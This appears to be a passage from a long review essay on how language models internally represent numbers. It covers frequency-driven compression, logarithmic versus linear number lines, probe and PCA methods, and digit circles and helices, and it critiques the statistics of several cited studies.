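If frequency shapes the scale, models that learned from different text should have different scales. Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues tested this in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They counted the whole numbers from 0 to 10,000 in four collections of training text and examined nine models trained on them. For each model, they used principal component analysis (PCA) to project the hidden states for numbers onto the single line along which the states varied most, then estimated how compressed the numbers were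 on that line. Number lines were less compressed in models whose training text had a slower drop in frequency as numbers got larger, as efficient coding predicts. Models with less compressed number lines were also more accurate at comparing numbers.

This is the most direct evidence so far, but it is limited. Four collections of text give at most four frequency curves, and models trained on different text usually differ in other ways too, such as their size or how they split numerals into tokens. A better model might have both a less compressed number line and more accurate comparisons without either causing the other. A single exponent also describes frequencies up to 10,000 only roughly, because that range includes recent calendar years.

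The choice of measurement method can decide whether a model looks more or less compressed than the theory predicts. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, defined a scaling factor β as the factor by which spacing grows from each tenfold step to the next. A logarithmic scale has a β of 1 and an evenly spaced one a β of 10, so the predicted *s*^0.227 would have a β of about 1.69. With PCA, the paper's estimates for six models ranged from 0.54 to 1.33, all more compressed than predicted. With the line that best tracked the numbers themselves, the estimates ranged from 1.15 to 14.87, and five of the six were above 1.69, or less compressed than predicted.

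### Other ways text could produce the scale

A network might simply record how common each number is. Zhou, Fu and colleagues write in *FoNE* that the representations of number tokens mainly reflect their frequency in text rather than their numerical properties. If frequency falls as any power of *s*, log frequency falls linearly with log *s*. A direction in the network that tracked log frequency would then look like a logarithmic number line, even if the network had not allocated its resolution efficiently. This would fit Cacioli's near-logarithmic measurements better than *s*^0.227 does. His evidence against the frequency explanation is a control with 26 nouns matched to the numbers for frequency, whose arrangement followed their meanings and hardly reflected frequency. But nouns differ in meaning in many more ways than numbers do, which could hide a frequency signal.

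The scale could also come from which words appear together. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) studies simple word representations that depend only on how often two words occur near each other, relative to what their individual frequencies would predict. This comparison largely cancels out how common each word is. The paper proves that if this relative measure depends only on the distance between two words on some underlying continuum, such as the time between two dates, the representations form smooth curves or circles. Its predictions also matched how large language models arrange months and historical years.

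The months still formed a circle in the right order even when the researchers deleted all information about which months occur near each other in Wikipedia, because words such as "ski" and "beach" carry information about the season. This theory would give a logarithmic scale for numbers if the tendency of two numbers to appear together depended on their ratio. That is plausible for, say, prices or populations, but it is a separate claim from saying that small numbers are common.

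### Training on altered frequencies

Cacioli acknowledges that his evidence is correlational and that settling the matter would require training models on altered distributions. An experimenter could train otherwise identical models on text in which number frequencies fall steeply, fall slowly, or rise. This would be the counterpart of teaching students new number symbols with controlled frequencies, as Krajcsi and colleagues did. The explanations make different predictions:

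- If models allocate resolution efficiently, the scale should follow *s*^(1−*a*). It should be evenly spaced when all numbers are equally common, and give more room to large numbers when those are more common.
- If models record log frequency, the scale should stay logarithmic for any steady power-law decline and disappear when all numbers are equally common. With irregular frequencies, the numbers should line up by how common they are and not by size.
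- If the scale comes from which words appear together, changing the frequencies should have little effect as long as those relationships survive.

Keeping those relationships intact is the difficult part. Changing "3 children" to "700 children" alters how common each number is but also makes the sentence absurd. Repeating documents that contain large numbers would avoid this problem but change the mix of topics.

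Fu and colleagues came closest to such an experiment, but in reverse. They trained models with 300 million parameters (adjustable values) on 10 billion tokens of web text. In one version, they replaced every number with a random draw from the overall distribution, so each number stayed as common as before but had nothing to do with the text around it. With only the numbers' frequencies to learn from, the models' representations still had the peaks at every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, but a probe could not use them to tell a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10.

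They did not test for a logarithmic scale, but they have published their models, so someone else could test for it. If the scale still appeared in the version with random numbers, frequency would be enough to produce it.

One small experiment did alter the frequencies. *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents* (2026) describes networks that learned to tell each other how many things there were, from one to five, partly through sketches. Some networks saw 700 examples of every number, while others saw between 100 and 700, with either the large or the small numbers more common. The complexity of the messages had no clear relation to frequency. However, five numbers are too few to reveal much about compression, and the complexity of a message is not a measure of a network's internal scale for numbers.

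The clearest precedent comes from vision. In *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that an image-recognition network was most sensitive to small changes in colour around the hues most common in its training images. When they shifted every hue by 90 degrees and trained the network again, its sensitivity shifted to match. When they rotated the images by 45 degrees, the network's sensitivity to the angles of lines shifted only partly, because some of it came from the network's design. Changing how often numbers appear in training might likewise shift a model's number scale only partly, if that scale also depends on how the model splits numerals.

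### Noise and limited capacity in a network

Ganguli and Simoncelli's derivation depends on noise in cells' responses. If cells responded identically to the same number every time, a system could tell any two numbers apart however it spaced them, so no spacing would be better than another. A transformer has no such noise, since the same text produces essentially the same hidden state. For a similar argument to apply, something else would have to limit how precisely a transformer can distinguish numbers. A transformer is also trained to predict the next token rather than to preserve information about numbers.

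Context is one candidate, because a number's hidden state varies with the sentence around it. In *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, Cacioli (2026) measured this variation in three models, using 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five sentences each. He expected the variation to grow with the number, as noise does on a linear scale that obeys Weber's law, but it shrank slightly. In one of the Llama models, the variation along the direction that tracks magnitude was proportional to about *s*^−0.19, where *s* is the number, so it was roughly a quarter as large at 1,000 as at 1. More common numbers varied more, perhaps because people use them in more kinds of sentence.

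Cacioli concludes that the models have the geometry of biological number systems but the opposite noise pattern. The contrast is probably less stark. Constant noise on a logarithmic scale is enough to produce Weber's law, so the fair benchmark is noise that does not change with magnitude. Once he corrected for overall differences between the sentences, the variation was nearly constant (about *s*^−0.007). This result still offers little support for efficient coding, in which a system has a fixed capacity and devotes most of it to common values. The estimate of the variation is also rough because it comes from only five sentences.

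Cacioli also suggests that the model has to represent numbers and everything else with the same few thousand values per hidden state. This is a constraint, but a single number line needs only one direction in that space, and it is unclear how much other information reduces the room available for numbers.

Limited training seems the most promising explanation. Benjamin and colleagues trained a very simple network to reproduce patches of natural images. The network had enough capacity to do this perfectly by copying its input, but it learned the patterns that varied most across the images first, and only unlimited training would have made it equally sensitive to all of them. In a separate test, they made each example of a rare line angle more informative, so that every angle carried the same total information about the right answers. The network was still more sensitive to the common angles.

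This could explain why a model would distinguish small numbers more finely than large ones even without any noise, although it does not predict a logarithm specifically. If limited training causes the compression, a model's number line should become less compressed as training goes on. Researchers could test this without altering any text by using models whose developers publish intermediate versions.

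## Measurements of magnitude inside language models

If training on text compresses a model's number scale, the compression should be detectable in the model's hidden states. An early paper, *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models* (Shah, Marupudi and colleagues, 2023), looked for it in six models, including BERT and GPT-2. Each had about 110 to 140 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

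### Digits from 1 to 9

Researchers gave each language model the numbers from 1 to 9, as digits and as words, and recorded the hidden states at every layer. For each pair of numbers, they calculated the cosine similarity of the hidden states, which is 1 when the two states point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. They used this similarity as a stand-in for human response time.

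They used R², the share of variation that a curve explains, to measure how well simple curves fitted these similarities. R² averaged 0.95 for the distance effect, 0.65 for the size effect and 0.79 for the ratio effect. The size effect was clearer for digits (0.84) than for number words (0.60 in lower case and 0.52 with a capital letter).

These figures are less impressive than they look, because Shah and colleagues averaged the similarities before fitting the lines for distance and size. For the distance effect, they averaged all pairs with the same numerical difference and fitted a straight line to the eight averages. If a model placed the digits exactly at their logarithms, and similarity fell in proportion to the gap, a straight line would explain 73 per cent of the variation across the 36 individual pairs but 99 per cent across the eight averages. Averaging hides the size effect, which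 in this example means that 1 and 2 are much further apart than 8 and 9.

The size test has a worse problem. Here the researchers averaged all pairs with the same smaller number, whatever the distance between the two. The number 1 has eight larger partners at an average distance of 4.5, while the only larger partner of 8 is 9. Pairs with a large smaller number are therefore also close pairs. On an evenly spaced line, the average distance for a smaller number *m* is (10 − *m*)/2, which falls in a perfectly straight line as *m* rises. A model with no compression at all would get a perfect score for the size effect, and a logarithmic one would do worse:

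| | Distance fit (R²) | Size fit (R²) | Correlation with a logarithmic line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, average | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Evenly spaced line | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Logarithmic line | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers arranged the nine numbers on a line so that the gaps matched the differences between hidden states as closely as possible. They then correlated the positions with the logarithms of the numbers. The models' correlations were much lower than an evenly spaced line would give. GPT-2 with digits had the highest, at 0.83, while BERT's final layer averaged −0.24. The positions of 2 and 9 departed most from a logarithmic line. In GPT-2, 2 was too far from 1, and 9 was too far from 8.

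I think the study is good evidence that numbers close in value have similar hidden states, but hardly any evidence of compression. Many ordered codes would pass its distance and size tests, including one for the first nine letters of the alphabet. A better test of the size effect would compare only pairs the same distance apart, such as 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on to 8 and 9.

### The same digits in different tasks

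Hu and colleagues applied the same approach to a wider range of models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math, a version of it with extra training on mathematics. They placed the numbers from 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic, order and other properties, such as "A number bigger than two is three". They took each number's hidden state from a layer about three-quarters of the way through the network.

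The distance and ratio effects were strong in every task analysed. The size effect was also stable in BERT, but in Qwen2.5-Math it appeared when the task was to give a bigger number or the next number, and not when it was to give a smaller number or the previous one.

The missing size effects are more surprising than they seem. This test also related similarity to the smaller number in each pair, so it too mixes size with distance. Even evenly spaced numbers would give a statistically significant correlation of 0.5 across the 36 pairs. If a task shows no size effect on this test, its numbers are therefore probably spaced irregularly, or spaced further apart as they get larger.

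The arrangement of the numbers was otherwise very similar across tasks. When the researchers rotated and rescaled the hidden states from one task to match those from another, the average mismatch was about 0.01, compared with 0.08 to 0.27 when they shuffled the numbers. However, the numbers mostly lay along different directions in the space of hidden states for each task, so a probe trained on one task may fail on another even if the number line is roughly the same.

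Qwen2.5-Math also represented magnitude separately from whether a number is odd or even. The direction separating odd from even numbers was at 88.8 degrees to the direction for magnitude, so moving along one barely changes the position on the other. This is not very surprising, because two unrelated directions among thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. The direction separating primes from composites was at 68.8 degrees to the direction for magnitude, perhaps partly because of the numbers chosen. The odd and even numbers from 1 to 9 both average 5, but the primes average 4.25 and the composites 6.75, so a line from one group's average to the other's also runs partly along magnitude.

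### Number lines across powers of ten

The digits from 1 to 9 cover too small a range to show much about compression, so AlQuabeh and colleagues used clusters of numbers around powers of ten: 1 to 20, 81 to 120, 981 to 1,020, and so on. Each prompt gave three examples of a number equal to itself and then the start of a fourth, as in "112=112, 1004=1004, 7=7, 998=". The researchers took the hidden state at the last equals sign and kept only the cases in which the model then repeated the number correctly.

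They projected these states onto a line with PCA, choosing the layer where that line captured the largest share of the variation. They then averaged the positions within each cluster and estimated β, the factor by which the gap between clusters grows at each tenfold step (1 for a logarithmic scale, 10 for a linear one).

As a control, they repeated the procedure with random strings of letters of matching length. They also tried partial least squares (PLS), a supervised method used to find a line related to the numbers' values. "Order" in the table is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the numbers or strings lie in perfect order along the line.

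| Model | Order, numbers (PCA) | β, numbers (PCA) | Order, letters (PCA) | β, letters (PCA) | β, numbers (PLS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 1.21 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 1.93 |

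With PCA, every β is far closer to 1 than to 10, so none of the models spaced the numbers evenly on this line. But their scales differ considerably. A β of 0.54 means that each gap is about half as large as the one before, so all numbers, however large, would fit within about 2.2 times the first gap. Only Mistral-7B both kept the numbers in order and spaced them nearly logarithmically. In Llama-3.1-8B, the order was so weak that its β of 1.14 means little.

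The models may also be recording only the length of a numeral, which would seem like a logarithmic scale because the number of digits is roughly the logarithm of the number. In Pythia-2.8B, letter strings gave almost the same order and the same β as numbers. Length is less likely to explain the results for GPT-2 Large or Llama-2-7B, where the letter strings were poorly ordered. In every model, a single line also accounted for more of the variation among numbers (31 to 60 per cent) than among letter strings (16 to 24 per cent).

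The clusters could have helped separate length from magnitude, because 999 and 1,000 differ in length but barely in value. Averaging the positions within each cluster discards this information.

The supervised method gave a higher β for every model. AlQuabeh and colleagues argue that this method distorts the spacing because it uses the numbers' values as its target, while PCA preserves the original geometry. Their argument has some merit, since the largest numbers dominate the target when values span several powers of ten. But PCA does not necessarily find magnitude. It finds whatever varies most, which could be length, and its line did not capture 40 to 69 per cent of the variation among numbers.

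The researchers also applied the supervised method to hidden states from questions that require a model to recall facts, namely celebrities' birth years and the populations of places. In Llama-3.1-8B, the order was fairly strong for birth years (0.84) and weaker for populations (0.63). In Llama-3.2-1B, it was 0.62 for populations but only 0.03 for birth years, even though the researchers had removed incorrect answers. A model that represents numbers in a prompt along a clear line may therefore not do the same for numbers it recalls from memory.

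### Linear or logarithmic?

*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) seems from its title to report the opposite. Zhu, Dai and Sui gave Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits, and trained probes to recover the numbers from the hidden states. The probes' estimates correlated very highly with the actual numbers at every layer. More flexible probes, which could have used a curved encoding, did no better than simple weighted sums.

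The conflict is mostly about the word "linear". Zhu and colleagues use it to mean that a weighted sum of the values in a hidden state can recover the number, not that the numbers are evenly spaced. They trained all their probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number, because the raw values covered too wide a range for a stable fit. A probe that successfully predicts a logarithm is, if anything, evidence for a logarithmic code, though later papers have sometimes presented this result as evidence for an evenly spaced one.

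The probes' success in predicting the logarithm is not very strong evidence, because the task is easy over such a wide range. With equal numbers of examples at each length from two to ten digits, a probe given only the length would already reach an R² of about 0.99. Two other results are more informative. The probes recovered the actual inputs better than a random number of the same length, so the hidden states do contain more than length. But fewer than half of the predictions at any layer were within 1 per cent of the right value, compared with about 2 per cent of predictions for a probe given only the length.

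The range of numbers in a test also affects whether a code looks linear. A logarithmic curve bends sharply near 1 but looks almost straight over a short stretch of large numbers. The midpoint between 1,000 and 1,100 is 1,050 on a linear scale and about 1,049 on a logarithmic one. Between 10 and 100, the midpoints are 55 and about 32. The following table shows how well a straight line would fit a perfectly logarithmic code.

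| Numbers tested | Fit of a straight line (R²) |
|---|---|
| Every number from 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.99 |
| Every number from 1 to 9 | 0.91 |
| Every number from 1 to 100 | 0.80 |
| 10, 100, 1,000 and so on up to 1,000,000 | 0.50 |

Cacioli similarly describes such a code as logarithmic overall but close to linear locally. A good linear fit over a narrow range is therefore very weak evidence that the code is linear, and researchers need to compare it with a logarithmic fit to the same numbers.

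*NumerosityVLM* (2026) compares logarithmic and linear fits for the language networks inside models that handle both pictures and text. In the stronger group of models, a logarithm explained 95 per cent of the variation in the positions of the numbers from 1 to 100 along the main PCA line, while a straight line explained 73 per cent. This is close to what a slightly noisy logarithmic code would produce. In the weaker group, the averages were 43 and 34 per cent, and the numbers were less well ordered. Even the good fit does not establish that the scale is logarithmic, because a logarithm would also explain more than 96 per cent of the variation over this range if the scale were *s*^0.227, as efficient coding predicts from Cacioli's number frequencies.

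What a supervised probe is trained to predict matters for the same reason. A probe that predicts raw values from 10 to 1,000,000 can get most of its score by separating the largest numbers from the rest, while one that predicts logarithms has to get every tenfold step about equally right. Yuchi and colleagues, like Zhu and colleagues, chose logarithms. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* reports that probes of Qwen3-4B-Base recovered the gap between two lengths much more accurately on a logarithmic scale than on an ordinary one. But those lengths were in different metric units, so the ordinary gaps would have varied enormously, which makes them harder to predict however the model represents length.

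One hidden state can also fit both a linear and a logarithmic description. For example, a network could represent each number with two values, one proportional to the number and the other to its logarithm. A projection onto the first would show an evenly spaced scale, and a projection onto the second would show a logarithmic one. Researchers would have to find out which value the network used before they could call either scale its number line. Real hidden states have thousands of values, so they have much more room to hold both scales.

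### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

Zhu and colleagues partly tested whether the model uses the direction found by the probe, though for addition rather than comparison. When they shifted Mistral-7B's activations along that direction in layers 14 to 19, the model gave a larger answer than before in 73 per cent of 1,000 problems. In one example, it answered 12,515 instead of 6,455 for 2,936 + 3,519. This suggests that the direction is related to the size of the answer. But any increase counted as a success, so the test does not show that the model computes with a precise position on a number line.

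Another of their experiments is evidence against a single magnitude. They gave Mistral-7B the sum 5,678 + 1,234 and replaced the hidden state at the last digit of 5,678 with the state at the last digit of 9,999. The model answered 6,913, as if the first number were 5,679 rather than 9,999, even though a probe can read the whole number from the hidden state at the last digit. The probe could also read the number at later words in the prompt, but replacing the states there had almost no effect. Much of the magnitude information that probes find may therefore be a by-product that the model does not use for the task.

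### Numbers in ordinary text

Most of these studies used bare numerals or very simple sentences. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, instead studied numbers in ordinary web text, sorted by order of magnitude from single digits to hundreds of millions. They tested Qwen3-4B and two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Probes recovered the order of magnitude moderately well, with R² between 0.54 and 0.69 on new examples at the best layer.

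But the orders of magnitude no longer formed a tidy line. When the researchers averaged the hidden states for each one, they needed four or five directions to capture 90 per cent of the variation between the averages, and the averages had no clear order along the main directions. The method could detect a line, since a single direction was enough for the column position in a table. The magnitudes probably didn't form one because numbers in text have many uses. A year, a price and a page number can have the same magnitude but little else in common.

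*Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously (Student Abstract)* (Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in language models from several major providers. Linear models recovered numbers with an R² of at least 0.95, but principal components explained less than 40 per cent of the variation in the representations. Recovery also got worse when numbers had more decimal places and when positive and negative numbers were mixed. A linear model can therefore recover numbers accurately even if magnitude is a fairly small part of what the language model represents about them.

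The evidence from individual units is also mixed. The cells that Nieder and Miller recorded in monkeys each had a bell-shaped response that peaked at a preferred number. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports a search for similar units in 17 language models with up to 72 billion parameters. Every model had at least one unit whose activity tracked number closely, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.98 on held-out numbers.

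Whether these units looked like the monkeys' cells depended on how the researchers chose them. Ranking units by their straight-line correlation with number produced only units whose activity steadily rose or fell, because a unit that peaks in the middle of the range scores badly. With a fairer criterion, the researchers found hundreds to thousands of bell-shaped units, like the monkeys' cells, in every model. Among each model's 30 best units, bell-shaped ones were common in Llama, Phi and Mistral models but rare or absent in Qwen models. Some units also responded similarly to "17" and "seventeen", so they were not just detecting a particular token.

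### Years

A numeral can have a different place on the scale when it refers to a year. In *The Other Mind*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Li, Yao and colleagues asked 12 models to rate the similarity of pairs of years from 1525 to 2524, and of the same numerals as plain numbers. For plain numbers, the difference between the logarithms best predicted most models' ratings.

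Most models' ratings of how similar years are fitted a scale centred on the present better than an ordinary logarithmic scale. The centred scale uses the logarithm of each year's distance from 2025, so 2015 and 2020, which are ten and five years away, are 0.69 apart, while 1525 and 1530 are only 0.01 apart. The ordinary logarithmic scale gives the two pairs nearly equal gaps, with the earlier pair slightly further apart. The pattern was clearer in larger models, which also tended to rate future years as more similar to one another than past years.

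The researchers chose 2025 as the reference year themselves, because estimating it from each model's data generally gave results they could not interpret. In a separate check, they looked for the stretch where neighbouring years seemed least similar. This gave a reference point of 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2024 for GPT-4o. These years are all in the recent past, but they differ enough that "the model's present" is a loose description.

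Li and colleagues then examined the internal activity of the ten models with public weights. Between 0.67 and 1.71 per cent of the units they examined responded much more strongly to numerals presented as years than to the same numerals presented as numbers. In several of the larger models, the average activity of these units was lowest near a particular year and rose roughly with the logarithm of the distance from that year in either direction. The best fit had an R² of 0.76, for past years in one layer of Qwen2.5-72B. That figure probably overstates the support for the theory, because they picked the best layer after fitting them all.

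The researchers see this as human-like, and the idea that distant times blur together is familiar. But they base the comparison on a general law of perception, without ratings from people for the same years. A more ordinary explanation, which they partly accept, is that people write much more about what distinguishes 2015 from 2020 than about what distinguishes 1525 from 1530. When they examined separate models that turn text into lists of values for searching and sorting, years in the distant past and future were already close together.

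Context can change the scale on which a language model represents numbers. For example, "Which is larger, 1530 or 2020?" and "Which is later, 1530 or 2020?" have the same answer, but a model may represent the numerals differently in each question.

### Changes from layer to layer

The scale for years also changed across the network's layers. In the Qwen models, probes recovered the ordinary logarithmic gap between two years best in the early layers and the gap centred on 2025 best in later layers. By the final layers, the ordinary gap had become much harder to recover. In the larger Llama models, the two gaps ended up about equally easy to recover.

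Representations of plain numbers also tend to become less orderly in later layers. *Do Large Language Models Perceive Orderly Number Concepts as Humans?* reports that a measure of how well these representations keep their order was high in the early layers and then fell in two stages. An analysis of Llama 3.1 linked the decline to the network first mixing in context and then preparing to predict the next token. This makes sense because the final hidden state has to indicate what comes next, which often doesn't depend on the current number's magnitude.

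Older models show some of the same decline. In the six models that Shah and colleagues tested, the average correlation with a logarithmic line fell from 0.64 in the first layer to 0.38 in the last. The distance fit fell only from 0.96 to 0.91.

However, the early layers may appear to order numbers better than they do. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the probes of Zhu and colleagues predicted nearly the same value for numbers of the same length. The predictions followed the true values closely by layer 10 and became noisier again towards the last layers. A rough estimate of length is enough to order most numbers when they span several powers of ten, but it cannot separate 8 from 9.

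The decline is not universal, since Hu and colleagues found a consistent arrangement of the numbers from 1 to 9 in both middle and late layers. Still, a study's findings can depend on which layer it examines. AlQuabeh and colleagues reported results from the layer where the numbers fell most closely along a single line, which was among the first few layers in most models. Those results may not describe the layers where the models compare numbers.

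## Measurements of digits, cycles and spelling inside language models

Language models can often add three-digit numbers exactly, which would be hard if their hidden states held only a rough magnitude. The magnitude probes of Zhu and colleagues were often off by more than 1 per cent, enough to turn 800 into 808. Researchers have therefore looked for codes that record a number exactly, and some of the codes they found do not resemble a number line.

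### Numbers on a circle

Suppose the digits 0 to 9 sit at equal intervals around a circle, like the hours on a clock, so that 9 is next to 0. The digits 1 and 9 are then two steps apart, while 1 and 5 are four steps apart. A network that relied on distances around this circle would distinguish 1 from 9 less easily than 1 from 5, which is the reverse of the distance effect in people.

The circle suits addition because adding becomes turning. Starting at 9 and moving four steps forward leads to 3, the last digit of 13. If the digit *a* sits at the angle θ*ₐ* = 36° × *a*, the last digit of *a* + *b* sits at θ*ₐ* + θ*_b*, and a standard formula gives its horizontal coordinate:

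cos(θ*ₐ* + θ*_b*) = cos θ*ₐ* cos θ*_b* − sin θ*ₐ* sin θ*_b*

A similar formula gives the vertical coordinate. A network that already has the coordinates of both digits therefore needs only a few multiplications, although it has to keep track of the carried 1 separately.

A circle with ten positions also tolerates noise, since a digit stays closest to its correct position if the error is less than 18°. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, suggest this tolerance as a reason for models to store digits. A 1 per cent error on a number line could turn 120 into 121, but a 1 per cent error in each digit would change none of them.

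The circle for the last digit does not by itself put numbers in order, because it has no lowest or highest point and contains no information about the tens. Even for single digits, no weighted sum of the two coordinates puts more than six neighbouring digits in the right order, because any such sum rises around one half of the circle and falls around the other. To order numbers, a network would have to cut the circle between 9 and 0 and compare the tens and hundreds first, or use a different code.

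### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva looked for such circles in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They gave each model the numbers up to 2,000 and trained a separate probe for each digit to predict that digit's position on a circle. On 200 numbers held out of training, the probes got every digit right 91 per cent of the time for Llama and 92 per cent for Mistral, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, so it must have learned about the digits from the way people use numerals.

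The same method worked much less well when the researchers wrote the numbers in other bases. Some of these comparisons are unfair, because a number near 2,000 has 11 digits in base 2 and the probes had to get all of them right. But bases 9 and 11 need four digits, as base 10 does, and accuracy was at most 12 per cent. Only base 5 came close to base 10, at 67 and 72 per cent. A number's last digit in base 5 follows directly from its last decimal digit, which may partly explain the higher accuracy.

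A single probe that had to place the whole number on one circle with 2,000 positions was right less than 1 per cent of the time. Levy and Geva take this as evidence against a code for the whole value. The evidence is weak because the positions are only 0.18° apart, so even a fairly precise number line would usually fail the test. Levy and Geva accept that the models may hold several redundant codes for the same number.

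It is also unclear whether the models store individual digits. A smooth circle on which numbers repeat every 100 would put 70 to 79 within an arc of about 32° and give every other group of ten its own arc, so a probe could read the tens digit from it perfectly. The results therefore fit smooth circles with periods of 10, 100 and 1,000 as well as they fit a circle for each digit.

Levy and Geva then tested whether Llama uses the circles. They gave it sums such as 375 + 0 and flipped one digit to the opposite side of its circle. Flipping the tens digit, for example, should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in 47 to 50 per cent. A similar edit along a magnitude direction produced the intended number less than 1 per cent of the time. The circles clearly affect the answer, but the edit was a strong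 one that multiplied the flipped components by 19, the largest factor at which the model still produced numbers.

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found separate groups of units inside language models that handle the ones, tens and hundreds in simple arithmetic. These groups appeared both in models that split numerals into digits and in models that do not.

The compatibility effect suggests that people also handle tens and units separately to some degree. But that effect depends on which number has the larger units digit, and distance around a circle is the same either way. In both 42 against 57 and 47 against 62, the units digits are 2 and 7, which are on opposite sides of the circle, so the units circle alone does not explain why people find the second pair harder.

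### Circles wrapped around a line

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that models represent numbers by combining a number line with circles. A point that moves steadily along a line while going round a circle traces a helix, like the thread of a screw. Their proposed helix has one line and four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Position along the line gives a number's approximate size, and positions on the circles give details such as its last digit and whether it is even.

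They tested this on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. They approximated the hidden state for the first number in one sum and inserted the approximation into a run on a different sum. They then measured how much this raised the model's score for the answer to the first sum. The table shows the best result in any layer for each approximation, as a share of the effect of inserting the full hidden state.

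| Approximation | Addition | Dividing by 5 and rounding down |
|---|---|---|
| Line and four circles | 86% | 83% |
| Four circles only | 82% | 78% |
| Smooth curve with no cycles | 37% | 83% |

The smooth curve did badly at addition but as well as the helix at rounded division, where the answer depends mostly on the size of the number. This suggests that the model uses different parts of its representation of numbers for different tasks. Magnitude may still matter a good deal for addition, because a circle with a period of 100 makes only one turn between 0 and 99, which makes it a bent number line whose ends nearly meet. The researchers included this circle partly because people write numbers in base 10, but a test limited to numbers below 100 can't show whether the pattern repeats.

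### The same waves in many models

On each circle, a coordinate rises and falls like a wave as the numbers increase. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared these waves in eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The study broke down the models' initial representations of number tokens into waves of different lengths, and found that all eight models had the same 63 strongest wavelengths. Choosing 63 makes the result look somewhat stronger, since it was the largest number at which the match was still perfect. But the wavelengths matched much less closely across models for a random sample of other tokens.

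The researchers also trained probes that combine many waves to recover a number's exact value from ordinary sentences about topics such as cooking and medicine. These probes were more than 80 per cent accurate in almost every layer, even for numbers left out of training. A probe trained on one layer usually worked on others, except the first and last. This suggests that Levy and Geva failed to recover whole values because they used a single circle.

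Number representations that fit waves well could still contain a number line, because any list of 1,000 values can be written as a sum of waves. For a steadily rising line, the longest waves dominate that sum. Some of the strongest shared wavelengths could therefore reflect magnitude.

Štefánik and colleagues then took multiplication and division problems that models had got wrong and pushed the hidden states towards the wave pattern for the right answer. This corrected up to 30 per cent of the errors in multiplication and 42 per cent in division, which shows that the waves can influence what a model writes. It is not a practical way to fix mistakes, because the researchers had to know the answer and picked the best strength of push for each layer.

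These findings may not apply equally to all models and tasks. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports tests on counts in newer open models, including versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. In early layers, a probe for a count's last digit often predicted a neighbouring digit, as it would if reading a smooth number line. The digit was easier to read in later layers, where accuracy ranged from 33 to 85 per cent across models. But changing the digit and wave features generally did not change the model's answer, except for the digit features in Gemma 4.

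### When a periodic pattern is useless

The periods of 2, 5 and 10 are even more widespread than Štefánik and colleagues' results suggest. Fu and colleagues found them in transformers, in several other kinds of language model, and in GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word a fixed list of values. The frequencies of numbers in text also have these periods, so a periodic pattern doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to use remainders.

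Fu and colleagues proved this mathematically. If a representation has no periodic signal at a given period, a probe that uses weighted sums can't read the remainder. However strong the signal is, though, the remainder may still be almost unreadable. Their proof puts each number *n* at one point on a line:

Position of *n* = *A* × (last digit of *n*) + *B* × (*n* without its last digit)

The strength of the signal at period 10 depends only on *A*. With *A* = 5 and *B* = 0.03, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 are at 35, 35.03 and 35.06, and all numbers ending in 7 form a tight cluster. With *B* = 31, they are at 35, 66 and 97, with numbers that have other last digits scattered between them. The signal is equally strong in both cases, but in the second a probe can identify the last digit of numbers up to 999 less than 11 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by guessing.

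In real networks, too, a strong periodic signal did not guarantee that a probe could recover remainders. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, on the same web text. They scored probes on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The LSTM had the stronger signal at period 10, but for remainders after division by 10 it scored close to 0, while the transformer scored 85. Adding shortcuts that let information skip layers raised the LSTM's score to 39.

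Whether a model learns a usable code for remainders also depends on its training text. When the researchers replaced the numbers in each passage with numbers from another, the transformer's score fell from 85 to 29, while the periodic signal barely changed. The model seems to learn last digits partly from the words and other numbers around each numeral. Even with unaltered text, probes for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 stayed near chance, so the model had not learned remainders in general.

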